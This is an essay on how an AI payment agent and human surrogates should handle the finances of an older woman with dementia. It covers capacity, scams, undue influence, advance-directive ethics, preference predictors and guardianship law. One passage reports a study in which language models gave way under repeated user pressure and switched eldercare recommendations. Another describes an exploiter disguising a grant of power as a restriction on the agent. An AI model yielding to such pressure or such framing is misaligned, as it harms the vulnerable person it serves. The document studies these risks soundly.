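- Stopping usually involves less information. To let an agent trade options, Ruth has to understand what options are and what she could lose. To stop it, she may only need to know that it will no longer trade.
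- A mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken grant and is easier to reverse.
- An objection has some force even when the person who makes it lacks capacity.

*Contentment is not consent*, an article about the confinement of disabled people, argues that a person's refusal should be respected even if they have no capacity. Consent gives someone else a legal power, so the person giving it must understand what they are handing over. A person who refuses is only declining to let others exercise power over them, which on this view doesn't require that understanding.

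If the premises hold, Ruth's agent should require much less evidence of understanding to obey "stop" than to accept a new power. Some ethicists hold a related view in medicine, that riskier choices require more capacity. A patient might then count as competent if she accepts a treatment and incompetent if she refuses it. The philosopher Mark Wicclair finds this unacceptable, because she is using the same abilities to answer the same question. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, a systematic review, identifies his objection as the most discussed argument in the debate.

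*Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* argues that a right answer is better evidence of ability than a wrong one, as it is in arithmetic. That works only where someone can identify the right answer, and nobody can for Ruth's charity gift. A better reply in her case is that revoking a power and granting one are separate decisions, so she can be good at one and bad at the other without inconsistency. Wicclair's objection still applies when "stop" and "carry on" are two answers to the same question, as they often are with a standing instruction.

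Taking risk into account does not always make it easier to stop something. In the interviews reported in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, several hospital psychiatrists said that they required more capacity for more dangerous decisions. One case involved a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. An assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat, but after a therapist concluded that the risk of choking was lower than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had it. Refusing treatment is often the dangerous choice, so this approach can make it harder to refuse. Srebnik and Kim (2006), in *Competency for Creation, Use, and Revocation of Psychiatric Advance Directives*, consider this approach common but warn against treating agreement with the doctor as proof of capacity, since a patient may agree to everything without understanding any of it.

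#### Canceling a scam payment

Suppose a caller claiming to be from Ruth's bank persuades her to have the agent send $1,800, which is under her $2,000 limit. Before the agent sends the money, she has a bad feeling and writes, "Don't send that." She cannot explain what worries her.

All four premises support obeying her. She only needs to know that she does not want this money sent, and if the payment turns out to be genuine, the agent can usually send it the next day. Requiring her to explain the scam first would protect the scammer. Obeying her will sometimes delay a real bill, but a late fee is normally worth accepting so that she can stop a theft on instinct.

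#### Canceling insurance

Now suppose Ruth sees a $210 premium for her long-term care insurance and writes, "Stop paying these people." This message looks just like the last one, but the case for obeying it is much weaker. If the policy lapses, she may be unable to buy another at her age and with her symptoms, just as she starts to need care. To decide well whether to keep or drop the policy, she has to understand what it covers, what care costs, and that she may not get the policy back if she drops it.

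Her objection still counts for something, since it is her money, but an objection can deserve weight without being decisive, as in *SAD v SED*. If the premium is not due for three weeks, the agent can ask her again on a better day before doing anything irreversible.

This example shows that stopping something does not always require less capacity. Ruth needs less understanding to end something when she could easily restart it and ending it does not remove a protection.

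#### A revocation prompted by an exploiter

Dennis is a man Ruth met online. He tells her that her daughter is after the house, and Ruth writes to the agent, "My daughter is not to see my accounts any more." She may understand this instruction perfectly, but no test of capacity, however strict, will reveal that Dennis has lied to her.

Lawyers distinguish incapacity from undue influence, in which someone uses pressure or trust to replace another person's judgment with their own. In Utah, relatives and others can ask a court to review what a financial representative has done. The court must dismiss the request if the person who granted the power of attorney asks it to, unless she lacks the capacity to revoke that power, according to the Utah Code. The Michigan Compiled Laws add an exception for cases where she asks for dismissal because of undue influence, fraud or duress.

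A strict test for revocation would not solve the problem, because the exploiter may be the representative. In *Pirie*, the relatives who argued that the man could not dismiss them owed him millions. An agent also cannot judge a new companion's motives from their involvement alone. In a judgment held by The National Archives, a woman took a man with Alzheimer's disease to be assessed for his capacity to revoke his power of attorney, make a new one and marry. The psychiatrist whose report she had commissioned concluded that he had the capacity to marry, but not to revoke or replace the power of attorney.

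Requiring little capacity to revoke access but a lot to grant it gives Ruth some protection against Dennis. He usually needs her to shut her daughter out and give him access, and he may only get her to do the first. But sometimes that is enough, because if Ruth already sends him money whenever he asks, her daughter's view of the accounts may be the only thing that would expose him.

He could also word a new power as a restriction on the agent. "Stop asking me before large payments," for example, would let $10,000 leave the account without the agent checking first. The agent should treat that message as a request to expand its powers, and require the same understanding Ruth would need to grant such a power from scratch.

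## Earlier, present and predicted wishes

Suppose Ruth has lost the capacity to decide about her charity gift, and money has become tight. The $200 a month could instead pay for a weekly trip to a garden center with her carer. She loves these trips, and she no longer recognizes the charity's name. Whoever decides for her must choose between continuing the gift, as she wished at 72, and paying for the trips, as she wishes at 78.

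Philosophers have argued for decades about a harsher version of this conflict, mostly in medicine. Their usual example is the advance directive, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines as instructions patients leave for medical decisions in case they lose capacity.

### Dworkin's argument for earlier wishes

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for following earlier wishes in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993). His example is Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom the medical student Andrew Firlik had described. Firlik found her severely incapacitated but also "one of the happiest people I have known" (Bae 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*).

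Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo, while well, had signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics could cure, her doctors would have to choose between following the directive and treating a cheerful patient. In another version, Margo had ordered that all her property go to charity if she developed Alzheimer's, so that nobody could spend it on her care, and an AI agent could carry out such an order within hours.

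Dworkin separates experiential interests from critical interests. People have experiential interests in things that are good because of how they feel, such as a fine meal or a walk in the woods. They have critical interests in what makes their life a good one as a whole, such as being close to their children or living by their convictions. His argument about Margo's well-being then runs as follows:

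1. Critical interests matter more to how well a life goes than experiential interests do.
2. Events can advance or damage a person's critical interests even if she never notices.
3. Forming critical interests takes a sense of one's life as a whole, which Margo no longer has.
4. Her only critical interests are therefore the ones she formed earlier, and her directive expresses them.

If all four steps hold, carrying out the directive is better for Margo, even though she would have enjoyed the life it cuts short.

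Dworkin also argues from autonomy. We respect people's choices partly because they usually know best what is good for them, but he thinks this cannot be the only reason, because we also let people make choices that they know are bad for them. In his view, autonomy protects the ability to shape a life that expresses one's own character. Margo has lost that ability, so her earlier decision has an authority that her present wishes lack. Dworkin allows that there might be other good reasons to treat Margo as she now wishes, but insists that this would violate her autonomy.

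Ruth's gift fits this argument fairly well, since she has cared about the cause for years. Her order to reinvest the rest of her income doesn't fit, because it was just a sensible way to handle spare cash, and her life as a whole won't have gone worse if the money is spent at garden centers instead. Most instructions people give a payment agent are like the reinvestment order, so Dworkin's argument protects far fewer standing instructions than it first seems to.

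### Dresser's objections

The American law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). One of her objections is that people who sign directives often know little about the condition they are planning for. A surgeon must explain an operation before the patient consents, but nobody has to explain dementia to someone signing a directive. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, also says in the Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* (2025) that people adapt after severe injuries, so their earlier wishes can be a poor guide to what they want later. At 72, Ruth might have refused to spend any money on a care home she would like at 80.

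Dresser also doubts that most people plan their lives as a whole. Many take things as they come, and for them, putting critical interests first is Dworkin's preference rather than their own. A defender of Dworkin can answer that such people need not sign an advance directive. That answer works for formal directives but is weaker for AI agents, because an agent will keep following an offhand instruction as closely as a considered one.

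Her main objection is that decisions should serve the patient who exists now, whose interests depend on what she can still experience. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a blunt statement of this view, that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients. The view is hard to accept in full when money is involved. If someone quietly steals $10,000 from Ruth, most people would say he has wronged her even if she never finds out and never lacks anything as a result. But a person can accept that unnoticed losses count and still think Ruth's weekly pleasure counts for more.

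Dresser's last objection is about personal identity. In an influential theory, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character. If dementia destroys enough of it, the woman who signed the directive may have little more right to bind the present patient than a stranger would. This argument has implausible consequences for money, because if Ruth at 80 were a different person from Ruth at 72, she would not own Ruth's savings or be entitled to her pension. A weaker version avoids this problem. Psychological connection comes in degrees, so an old instruction could lose authority gradually as the connection weakens, though nobody has a way to measure how much authority is left.

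*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* reaches a similar conclusion without dividing Ruth into two people. It argues that respecting a person's autonomy means honoring only the desires she still has, so stopping the gift does not override Ruth if she no longer cares about the charity. This argument needs an explanation of why patients' wishes still bind their doctors during a temporary loss of capacity. A plausible one is that a delirious person keeps her convictions and will act on them again, while someone with severe dementia may have lost hers for good. But it can be hard to be sure the loss is permanent, because a few people emerge from such states with their old attitudes intact.

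### Jaworska and the capacity to value

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's framework but argues that people with dementia can still form critical interests. In her view, a person needs only the ability to value things to have such interests, and this ability does not require a view of one's whole life.

Someone who values a thing, rather than just wanting it, thinks she would be making a mistake if she stopped caring about it, and her sense of her own worth may depend on how well she lives up to it. Jaworska gives the example of Dr. B, a man with Alzheimer's disease who was taking part in a psychologist's research. He considered the research real work and dismissed the activities at his day center as "filler". Alzheimer's damages memory early, so he might not have been able to relate the project to the rest of his life, but he still cared about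 it.

In Jaworska's view, respecting the autonomy of a person who can still value things but cannot work out how to act on her values requires other people to work that out for her. An AI agent could be well suited to this. If Ruth, at 78, cares that her grandson finishes college, her agent may be able to act on that value even if she does not understand tuition deadlines or tax rules.

Jaworska's view allows some present wishes to be refused. In another of her examples, a person with dementia badly wants a new truck but doesn't see that buying it would threaten his grandchildren's financial security, which he values. Refusing him the truck could respect what he cares about now, without appealing to what he cared about in the past.

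It is hard to tell a value from a desire. Ruth's carer might look at, for example, whether Ruth returns to the subject on different days, gives a reason, or feels she has let someone down. Dementia makes all of these signs less reliable. Ruth may repeat herself because she has forgotten that she already raised the subject, and Dennis, the man she met online, may have made her feel that she has let someone down. Still, Jaworska's objection to Dworkin is strong for people in the early and middle stages, who are also the most likely to send messages to an agent. Dworkin's argument fits Ruth better once she no longer cares about anything in the way Jaworska describes, but by then she will probably have stopped giving instructions.

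### Substituted judgment and best interests

Representatives are usually supposed to apply one of two legal standards. Under substituted judgment, they decide as the person would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) splits this standard into two parts: the question of what the person would choose in her current circumstances if she had capacity, and the moral claim that others ought to make that choice for her.

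To answer the question, Ruth's daughter needs to know what her mother valued and which values she put first when they conflicted. It would help to know whether Ruth ever cut her giving in a year when money was tight. The daughter can then imagine that Ruth became lucid for ten minutes, understood her situation, and knew that the dementia would return. Imagining Ruth in perfect health would not help, because she would then have no carer and probably no shortage of money. In her ten lucid minutes, Ruth might well say, "Stop the gift and let me have my garden center." So substituted judgment does not always favor the older instruction.

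Under the best-interests standard, representatives choose whatever is best for the person overall. To do this, the daughter needs facts about the present, such as what her mother enjoys, what frightens her, what her care will cost and how long her savings will last. She also needs a view about how to weigh pleasure against principle. Dworkin and Dresser would therefore disagree about Ruth's best interests, as they do about Margo's, because Dworkin would count the gift as part of what is good for Ruth.

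Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that a person's preferences matter under both the substituted judgment and best interests standards, because getting what one prefers is usually good evidence of doing well. The standards differ most when there is no evidence of what Ruth would prefer. A representative then has no basis for a substituted judgment, but can still judge that heating and food are in her best interests.

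Medical ethicists commonly set a fixed order for surrogates, the people who decide for a patient, to follow. Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe it in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Surrogates should first follow wishes that the patient expressed while she had capacity. If there are none, they should infer her wishes from her values and past choices, and only if that fails should they turn to her best interests. The duty to follow a principal's known expectations under the American power of attorney act has much the same structure. This order gives no separate place to what a person without capacity wants today, so it would support Margo's directive. English law instead includes past and present wishes in a single judgment about best interests, without ranking them.

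### Reading an instruction in the present

Agency law keeps old instructions up to date by tying their interpretation to the time when the agent acts. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement of Agency (Third), an agent's authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's objectives "when the agent determines how to act". Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, argued in a 2014 essay on the interpretation of instructions that an agent's duty of loyalty governs how the agent reads them. The agent must not exploit a loophole in the instructions or follow them so literally that doing so defeats the principal's purpose.

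Suppose Ruth, at 72, told her agent to renew her newspaper subscription every year. By 76 her eyesight is poor, and she listens to the radio instead. Her instruction covers another renewal, but a loyal agent would doubt that she still wants it and ask her.

This account works less well in dementia because asking Ruth helps only while her answers are reliable, as with her $2,000 rule. The term "present wish" also becomes ambiguous. It could mean what Ruth wants this afternoon, what she still values in Jaworska's sense, or what she would want if she were lucid. These are mostly the same for a principal with capacity, so agency law has had little need to choose between them.

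Software may also treat a user's insistence as evidence of a strong wish. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested language models on 112 eldercare cases in which the patient could plausibly have been the one asking. By the fifth turn, the models had switched their recommendation in about 15% of cases if the user stayed neutral, and in about 45% if the user kept expressing a preference for a worse option. It made almost no difference whether the user was the patient or a caregiver. Someone with dementia may ask for the same thing five times because she has forgotten the first four, and a model that gives way under repetition would treat this symptom as a strong wish.

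### How well relatives know a person's wishes

Substituted judgment depends on someone being able to tell what the person would have chosen. The 2006 review *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, by Shalowitz and colleagues, pooled 16 studies that tested this assumption. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates guessed the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right 50% of the time on a question with two possible answers.

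Surrogates were no more accurate when patients had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. More recent summaries also report frequent errors. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) puts the error rate between a third and a half, and Wilkinson and colleagues describe a study in which surrogates correctly guessed a patient's wishes about joining medical research only a little over half the time.

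Some of the error arises because people's preferences change. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care stayed the same over time. A daughter who knew exactly what her mother wanted in one year could be wrong on about three answers in ten a few years later. This also complicates Dworkin's position, because a directive may record a view that the person had dropped while she still had capacity.

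People may want more from a surrogate than accuracy. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 54% of patients would rather have their surrogate make the decision. The estimate is very uncertain (the interval is 17% to 90%), mainly because one study reported 2% while the others all reported more than 57%. But if Ruth would rather leave a choice to her daughter than have somebody reconstruct her own opinion, even a perfect reconstruction would not be what she wanted.

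### Patient preference predictors

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed that a statistical model could help surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences more accurately. Their patient preference predictor would use large surveys in which people say what treatment they would want in various situations. It would use facts about a patient, such as age, sex, education and religion, to estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler imagined three ways to use it: as an aid to discussion, as a default that a surrogate could reject, or as a stronger default that could be overridden only for a compelling reason.

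Critics complained that this treats a patient as a typical member of her group. The personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, is meant to address that objection. A large language model would be trained further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and her answers to hypothetical choices. The surrogate could then ask the model what she would have wanted. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who proposed the P4, wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype.

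Other researchers have built something close to the P4, although without a language model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used what a hospital record would probably contain, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the people's own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had previously published doubts about whether the P4 was feasible.

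Language models have scored about the same on medical choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost to the patient. The 50 patients were synthetic, built from real patients' answers. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 53% with five examples, barely better than chance, and 64% with ten. In a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same group noted that it was still unclear whether such models can capture how one patient differs from another.

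Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4, given interviews with people, predicted their attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. That figure is relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. They matched about 81% of them, so the model matched roughly 69%. Newer models may do better, but no model can predict a person's answers much more consistently than the person repeats them.

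### AI agents in advance care planning

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to an AI agent that speaks for them. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, each trained an agent called ACPAgent, which ran on GPT-4o. They entered what they valued in daily life, their goals for care, and how much pain or cost they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness. In each scenario, they recorded whether they would want CPR, then read the agent's recommendation and reasoning and said whether they agreed.

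Participants agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page for a tool meant to help people aging alone, reports the same percentage for an early prototype. But the participants had read the agent's argument before they answered. The study's table of decisions shows that the recommendation matched the choice they had already recorded in 56 cases, or 75%. In the other nine cases of agreement, the agent recommended the opposite and the participant accepted it. Always guessing the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 choices, three fewer than the agent.

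The nine conversions may have happened because the agent helped people see what their own values implied, as Sim and colleagues are inclined to think, or simply because it was persuasive. Nine of the fifteen participants also changed at least one stated preference during the session, so their views were not firmly fixed. If someone like Ruth at 78, who tends to say yes, agreed with the agent after the fact, that would be very poor evidence that it had understood her.

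The participants disagreed about what such an agent should do. Some wanted help working out their own values or practice with hard cases, while others wanted it to defend their wishes against relatives, or to make decisions subject to human approval. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, considers the most ambitious of these roles, in which a patient authorizes a chatbot, or "roboagent", to make medical decisions after she loses capacity. Roboagents include personal AI companions that have learned about the patient and chatbots with no training on her values. The essay raises problems of consent, bias and family trust and calls for legal clarity.

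Using a chatbot that knows nothing about the patient as a surrogate is hard to defend under substituted judgment, since it could only give its own view or the average person's. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* reports that researchers asked five chatbots whether a chatbot could be a patient's surrogate. Four rejected the idea and one changed the subject. A human ethicist was more open to it, as long as the chatbot conveyed the patient's likely wishes instead of its own opinion.

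### Objections to relying on predictions

#### A prediction is not a decision

Funer and Hempeler borrow an argument from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs one makes a decision, just as someone who signs a contract makes a contract. Ruth's daughter cannot treat a contract as signed just because she is confident that her mother would have signed it.

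Earp and colleagues largely accept this, and they would use a P4 only if the patient has left no clear decision. Somebody then has to predict her wishes anyway, so it is fair to compare the P4's prediction with a tired relative's guess. They also welcome a suggestion from other scholars that a model could draft a person's directive while she still has capacity, for her to correct and approve. This is the best use proposed for a predictor, because she could catch its mistakes and her approval would make the directive her own decision.

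#### Thin data

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that if a patient's messages show what she wanted, her family should read the messages. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people, in a voice that sounds like hers, and the family cannot tell whether an answer came from her messages or from those patterns. Training also strips out the context, so a joke from ten years ago may count as much as a serious talk last spring. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with the date and source.

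That tool is clearly better when there is a statement to find. The dilemma is less convincing when a person's preference shows only in a pattern of choices. Twenty years of Ruth's payments might prove that she puts family before comfort, even though no single payment does. A model could detect this from her own choices, without using anyone else's. But current language models may not be good at this. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a transplant, and the models' predictions of that person's other decisions hardly improved. A simple statistical model fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy when the person had to choose one patient.

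#### Bias

Medical records also reflect how hospitals have treated different groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on these records might predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation even though she has never said so. Human surrogates have biases too, but a widely used model would repeat the same bias in thousands of cases, while a relative usually decides for only one patient.

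These objections do not seem to put most people off. Refolo and colleagues report a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide. The predictor would only inform the decision, a much smaller role than that of a roboagent, which would make it.

### From medical choices to money

Almost all of this evidence is about medical treatment, and most of it is about hypothetical emergencies. The 68% figure doesn't measure how well Ruth's daughter could guess which bills, gifts or treats her mother would pay for. She might do better than 68%, because she has probably watched her mother spend money for decades but has never seen her choose whether to be resuscitated. But she may expect to inherit what her mother doesn't spend, which could bias her guesses.

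An agent can make many payments without predicting what the person would want. Almost everyone wants the electricity to stay on, so the agent does not need a model of Ruth's personality to pay that bill. Similarly, Earp and colleagues argue that a patient's preferences matter most when no treatment is clearly best.

Financial predictions are also easier to test while the principal is well. Each time the agent asks Ruth to approve a payment over $2,000, it could record its guess before she answers. After forty requests it would have a track record, which no resuscitation predictor can have for a single patient. If Ruth approved 36 of the 40, an agent that always guessed "yes" would score 90% without using any information about her, so the guesses on the four refusals matter most. Approvals she gave at 74 also cannot show what she would want after moving into a care home.

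The payments are a less reliable record of Ruth's wishes than they seem. People can only buy what they can afford, and they forget to cancel what they no longer use. After six years of automatic payments, her account would also reflect the agent's actions as much as her wishes. If the agent then inferred her wishes from the account, it would be treating its own past actions as evidence of what she wanted.

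If there is little evidence of Ruth's wishes, a model will fall back on its defaults, which may not suit her. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and both favoured the earlier reward more than people do. Those models are long out of date, and current ones may lean the other way, but a small bias in either direction would matter over ten years of managing Ruth's savings.

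The conflict between earlier and present wishes is often milder with money. Margo's doctors must either treat her pneumonia or not, while Ruth's $200 can be divided. Ruth's daughter could send $100 to the charity and pay for a garden center trip every other week, then change the split next month if Ruth lost interest in plants. Selling Ruth's house to pay for her care is closer to the medical cases, because it is a single decision that is hard to reverse and her past spending is little help in predicting what she would want. Relatives and models have both predicted medical choices poorly, so their predictions about the sale may also be unreliable.

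## Guardianship

If Ruth loses the capacity to manage her money before signing a power of attorney, someone has to ask a court for the authority to manage it. Families may also have to go to court when a power of attorney exists but fails, as Linda Miller's springing power did because nobody had her doctor's written confirmation.

A guardian is someone a court appoints to make decisions for a person who lacks capacity. Many American states use "guardian" for personal matters such as housing and medical care and "conservator" for money, while English courts appoint "deputies" for either. Ruth would need a conservator, but the two American procedures are similar enough that "guardian" can cover both unless the difference matters.

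Each American state has its own guardianship law. The newest model for these laws is the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act of 2017, from the Uniform Law Commission, which also drafted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. Kansas's version took effect on January 1, 2026. Idaho passed a version in March 2026 that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

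### From petition to hearing

Ruth or anyone interested in her welfare can begin a case by filing a petition. Kohn and English (2022), in *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships*, explain the procedure under the 2017 act, which they helped to draft. The petition must explain why less restrictive options would not meet Ruth's needs, and must name any person "known to have routinely assisted" her with decisions in the previous six months, so that they receive notice of the hearing. The company that provides her AI agent is legally a person and might count, though the agent itself is not. If nobody mentions the agent, a judge could decide who should manage Ruth's money without learning that the agent already manages it.

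Under the model act, the court then appoints a trained visitor, who reports which tasks Ruth can manage alone, which she can manage with help or technology, and which she cannot manage at all. The appointment is optional in Kansas, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2025). But a Kansas court must order a professional evaluation of Ruth's cognitive and practical abilities if there is enough initial evidence that she needs a guardian.

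A Kansas court must also appoint a lawyer for Ruth, whether or not she can pay. The model act lets states instead appoint one only if she asks (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, *New uniform law expands protections in adult guardianship proceedings*, 2017). The lawyer must argue for what Ruth wants, even if the lawyer thinks she needs a guardian. Ruth normally has to attend the hearing, but the judge can hold it at her care home or let her join by video. In Kansas she can demand a jury.

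To appoint a guardian for her money, the Kansas court needs clear and convincing evidence that:

- Ruth cannot manage her property because she has trouble taking in information or making or communicating decisions, even with support or technology
- she needs a guardian to prevent harm or a serious loss of property, or to obtain money for her care
- no less restrictive arrangement would meet her needs

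An AI agent could affect the first and third findings. If the agent's explanations let Ruth follow her finances, she may not meet the test of incapacity, as under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. If she no longer understands the bills but the agent pays them reliably, her lawyer could still argue that the agent is a less restrictive alternative, because the Kansas definition includes "appropriate technological assistance". That argument is weak if nobody supervises the agent, since Ruth would then depend on instructions that no one can change.

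### Full, limited and one-off orders

A full order gives the guardian every power that state law allows, and a limited order gives only some of them. Under the 2017 act, a court may not make a full order if a limited one would meet the person's needs. It also may not add powers that are not yet needed, even if it expects a disease such as Alzheimer's to make them necessary later. At 78, Ruth might therefore lose control of her investments but keep control of her charity gift and everyday spending. Under either kind of order, she keeps the right to challenge it and to consult a lawyer about doing so.

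Earlier laws also allowed limited orders, but full orders were less work. A petitioner could ask for all available powers instead of listing the necessary ones, and a judge could avoid seeing the same family again as the disease progressed. The 2017 act makes full orders harder to get by requiring the petitioner to explain why a limited order would not be enough and the judge to make specific findings to support that conclusion. Utah Code's *Findings -- Limited guardianship preferred -- Order of appointment* (2025) likewise directs courts to prefer limited guardianship.

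A court can also solve a single problem without appointing a guardian. It could approve the sale of Ruth's house, arrange a contract for her care, or bar Dennis from her property if his access puts her at serious risk of financial harm. The court must still follow much the same procedure and find that she meets the test of incapacity. But Ruth does not necessarily lose the right to make later decisions, and the court has no guardian to monitor. An order like this suits a house sale better than monthly investing, which needs someone to keep making choices.

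When a problem cannot wait for a full hearing, Kansas courts can appoint an emergency guardian for 30 days, with up to three 30-day extensions. While a petition for control of Ruth's money is pending, they can also order steps to preserve her property without first notifying anyone else.

### Supervision and restoration of rights

Before a Kansas guardian can act, she must swear an oath and complete a basic course on her duties. The court then issues letters of office, which certify her authority and state any limits on it. A guardian who manages money normally also provides a bond, a financial guarantee that she will carry out her duties faithfully. The court can waive the bond only if the person under guardianship does not need that protection.

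Within 60 days, the guardian must file a list of Ruth's property and a plan for managing it. After that, the guardian must report to the court every year and get its permission for 16 kinds of action. A representative under a power of attorney normally does none of this. Ruth pays for much of the extra protection, because the guardian and the lawyers can claim reasonable fees from her property if the court approves.

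Ruth can ask the court to restore her rights if she recovers or never needed a guardian. Under the 2017 act, she can do this without following the usual court procedure. If she presents enough evidence to support ending the guardianship, the court must end it unless someone proves that she still needs it. This rule could matter a great deal to someone whose confusion came from an infection. It will help fewer people with advancing dementia, though some of them may have had a guardianship order that was too broad from the start.

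### Deputies in England and Wales

The Court of Protection can appoint a deputy for someone who has lost capacity and has no lasting or enduring power of attorney. The deputy may be a relative, a friend, a professional such as a solicitor, or a local authority. If nobody suitable is willing, or the case is especially complex, the court can appoint someone from a panel of professional deputies. The panel grew from 52 members to 127 in January 2026.

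There were 64,456 deputyships at the end of March 2026, 5.6% more than a year earlier, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Deputies send the Office an annual report on the person's money and the decisions they have made, and pay for supervision out of that person's funds. In 2025–26, staff took an average of 22 working days to review a report, against a target of 15.

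The Office received 13,183 concerns about deputies, representatives and others it oversees, and accepted 3,645 for investigation. The average investigation lasted 198 working days, or about nine months, against a target of 70. If a dishonest deputy had told an AI agent to send him money every month, the agent could have made about nine payments during an average investigation.

About 13% of investigations led to court action. Another 82% needed no further action, because the investigation had resolved the problem or no evidence supported the concern. These figures do not measure how often deputies abuse their position, because they cover both deputies and representatives, and many victims have nobody to report a concern for them.

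### What is known about American guardianships

The usual estimate of 1.3 million open adult guardianship cases in the United States dates from 2016. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* traces it to the National Center for State Courts, whose researchers had suggested 1.5 million in 2011. Both figures are extrapolated from incomplete state data, so the difference between them doesn't show that the number of cases fell. Business Insider reported an estimate by Brenda Uekert, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, that courts oversee at least $50 billion in assets. Thompson (2021) had already cited that estimate, so it is also several years old.

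The legal advocacy group Justice in Aging calls detailed data on guardianship "almost nonexistent" and blames outdated technology, locally run courts and a lack of money. There is also no reliable national average for the cost of a guardianship or the time it takes to obtain one.

Evidence suggests that courts rarely make limited orders. Kohn and English cite a 2014 survey of 4,000 files in ten Iowa counties, in which limited orders made up 1% of adult guardianships and 2% of adult conservatorships. In Washington, DC, at least 84% of the guardianships granted to people with intellectual and developmental disabilities from 2015 to 2017 were full and permanent. Neither study is strong evidence about people like Ruth, because only 10% of the Iowa appointments were due to Alzheimer's disease or another dementia, and the Washington study did not cover dementia. Both also predate the laws based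 on the 2017 act, so they cannot show whether its incentives work.

Nobody knows how common abuse by guardians is. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, asked court officials in six states about it for a 2016 report, and none consistently tracked cases. The Senate Special Committee on Aging received more than 100 responses to an inquiry it reported on in 2018, and many described abuse. The responses show that abuse happens around the country, but not how often. AARP's *Adult Guardianship* says that most guardians perform their duties properly, and Thompson reports that most guardianships are run by relatives and benefit the person. Both may well be right, but court records are too poor to confirm either claim.

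The evidence that courts monitor guardians weakly is stronger. A court that doesn't know how many guardianships it oversees is unlikely to be checking every annual report. AARP also describes public guardians, who usually serve people with little money, as frequently understaffed and underfunded.

### A guardian alongside a representative

Suppose Ruth did sign a power of attorney for her daughter, and her son now asks a court to make him guardian. Kansas law treats a power of attorney as a less restrictive alternative, so the court should refuse if the daughter is managing well and has all the authority she needs. The court might appoint him if the document leaves out an important power or if his sister is misusing it.

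An older model act let a guardian revoke a power of attorney, as Ruth could have while she had capacity. Section 108 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act leaves that decision to the court, so the son, as guardian, could not dismiss his sister as agent, although she would have to account to him.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wanted to respect the principal's choice of representative and assumed that a guardian would add to the representative's authority. If a daughter acting as representative has been stealing and the court appoints her brother as guardian for that reason, it can end her authority at the same time. In the model act, the sentence that preserves a representative's authority is in brackets, meaning that states are invited to adapt it, so families need to check their own state's version.

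Ruth can also use her power of attorney to nominate a guardian in case she ever needs one. People typically nominate their representative, which makes it harder for another relative to take control of the principal's money through a guardianship case.

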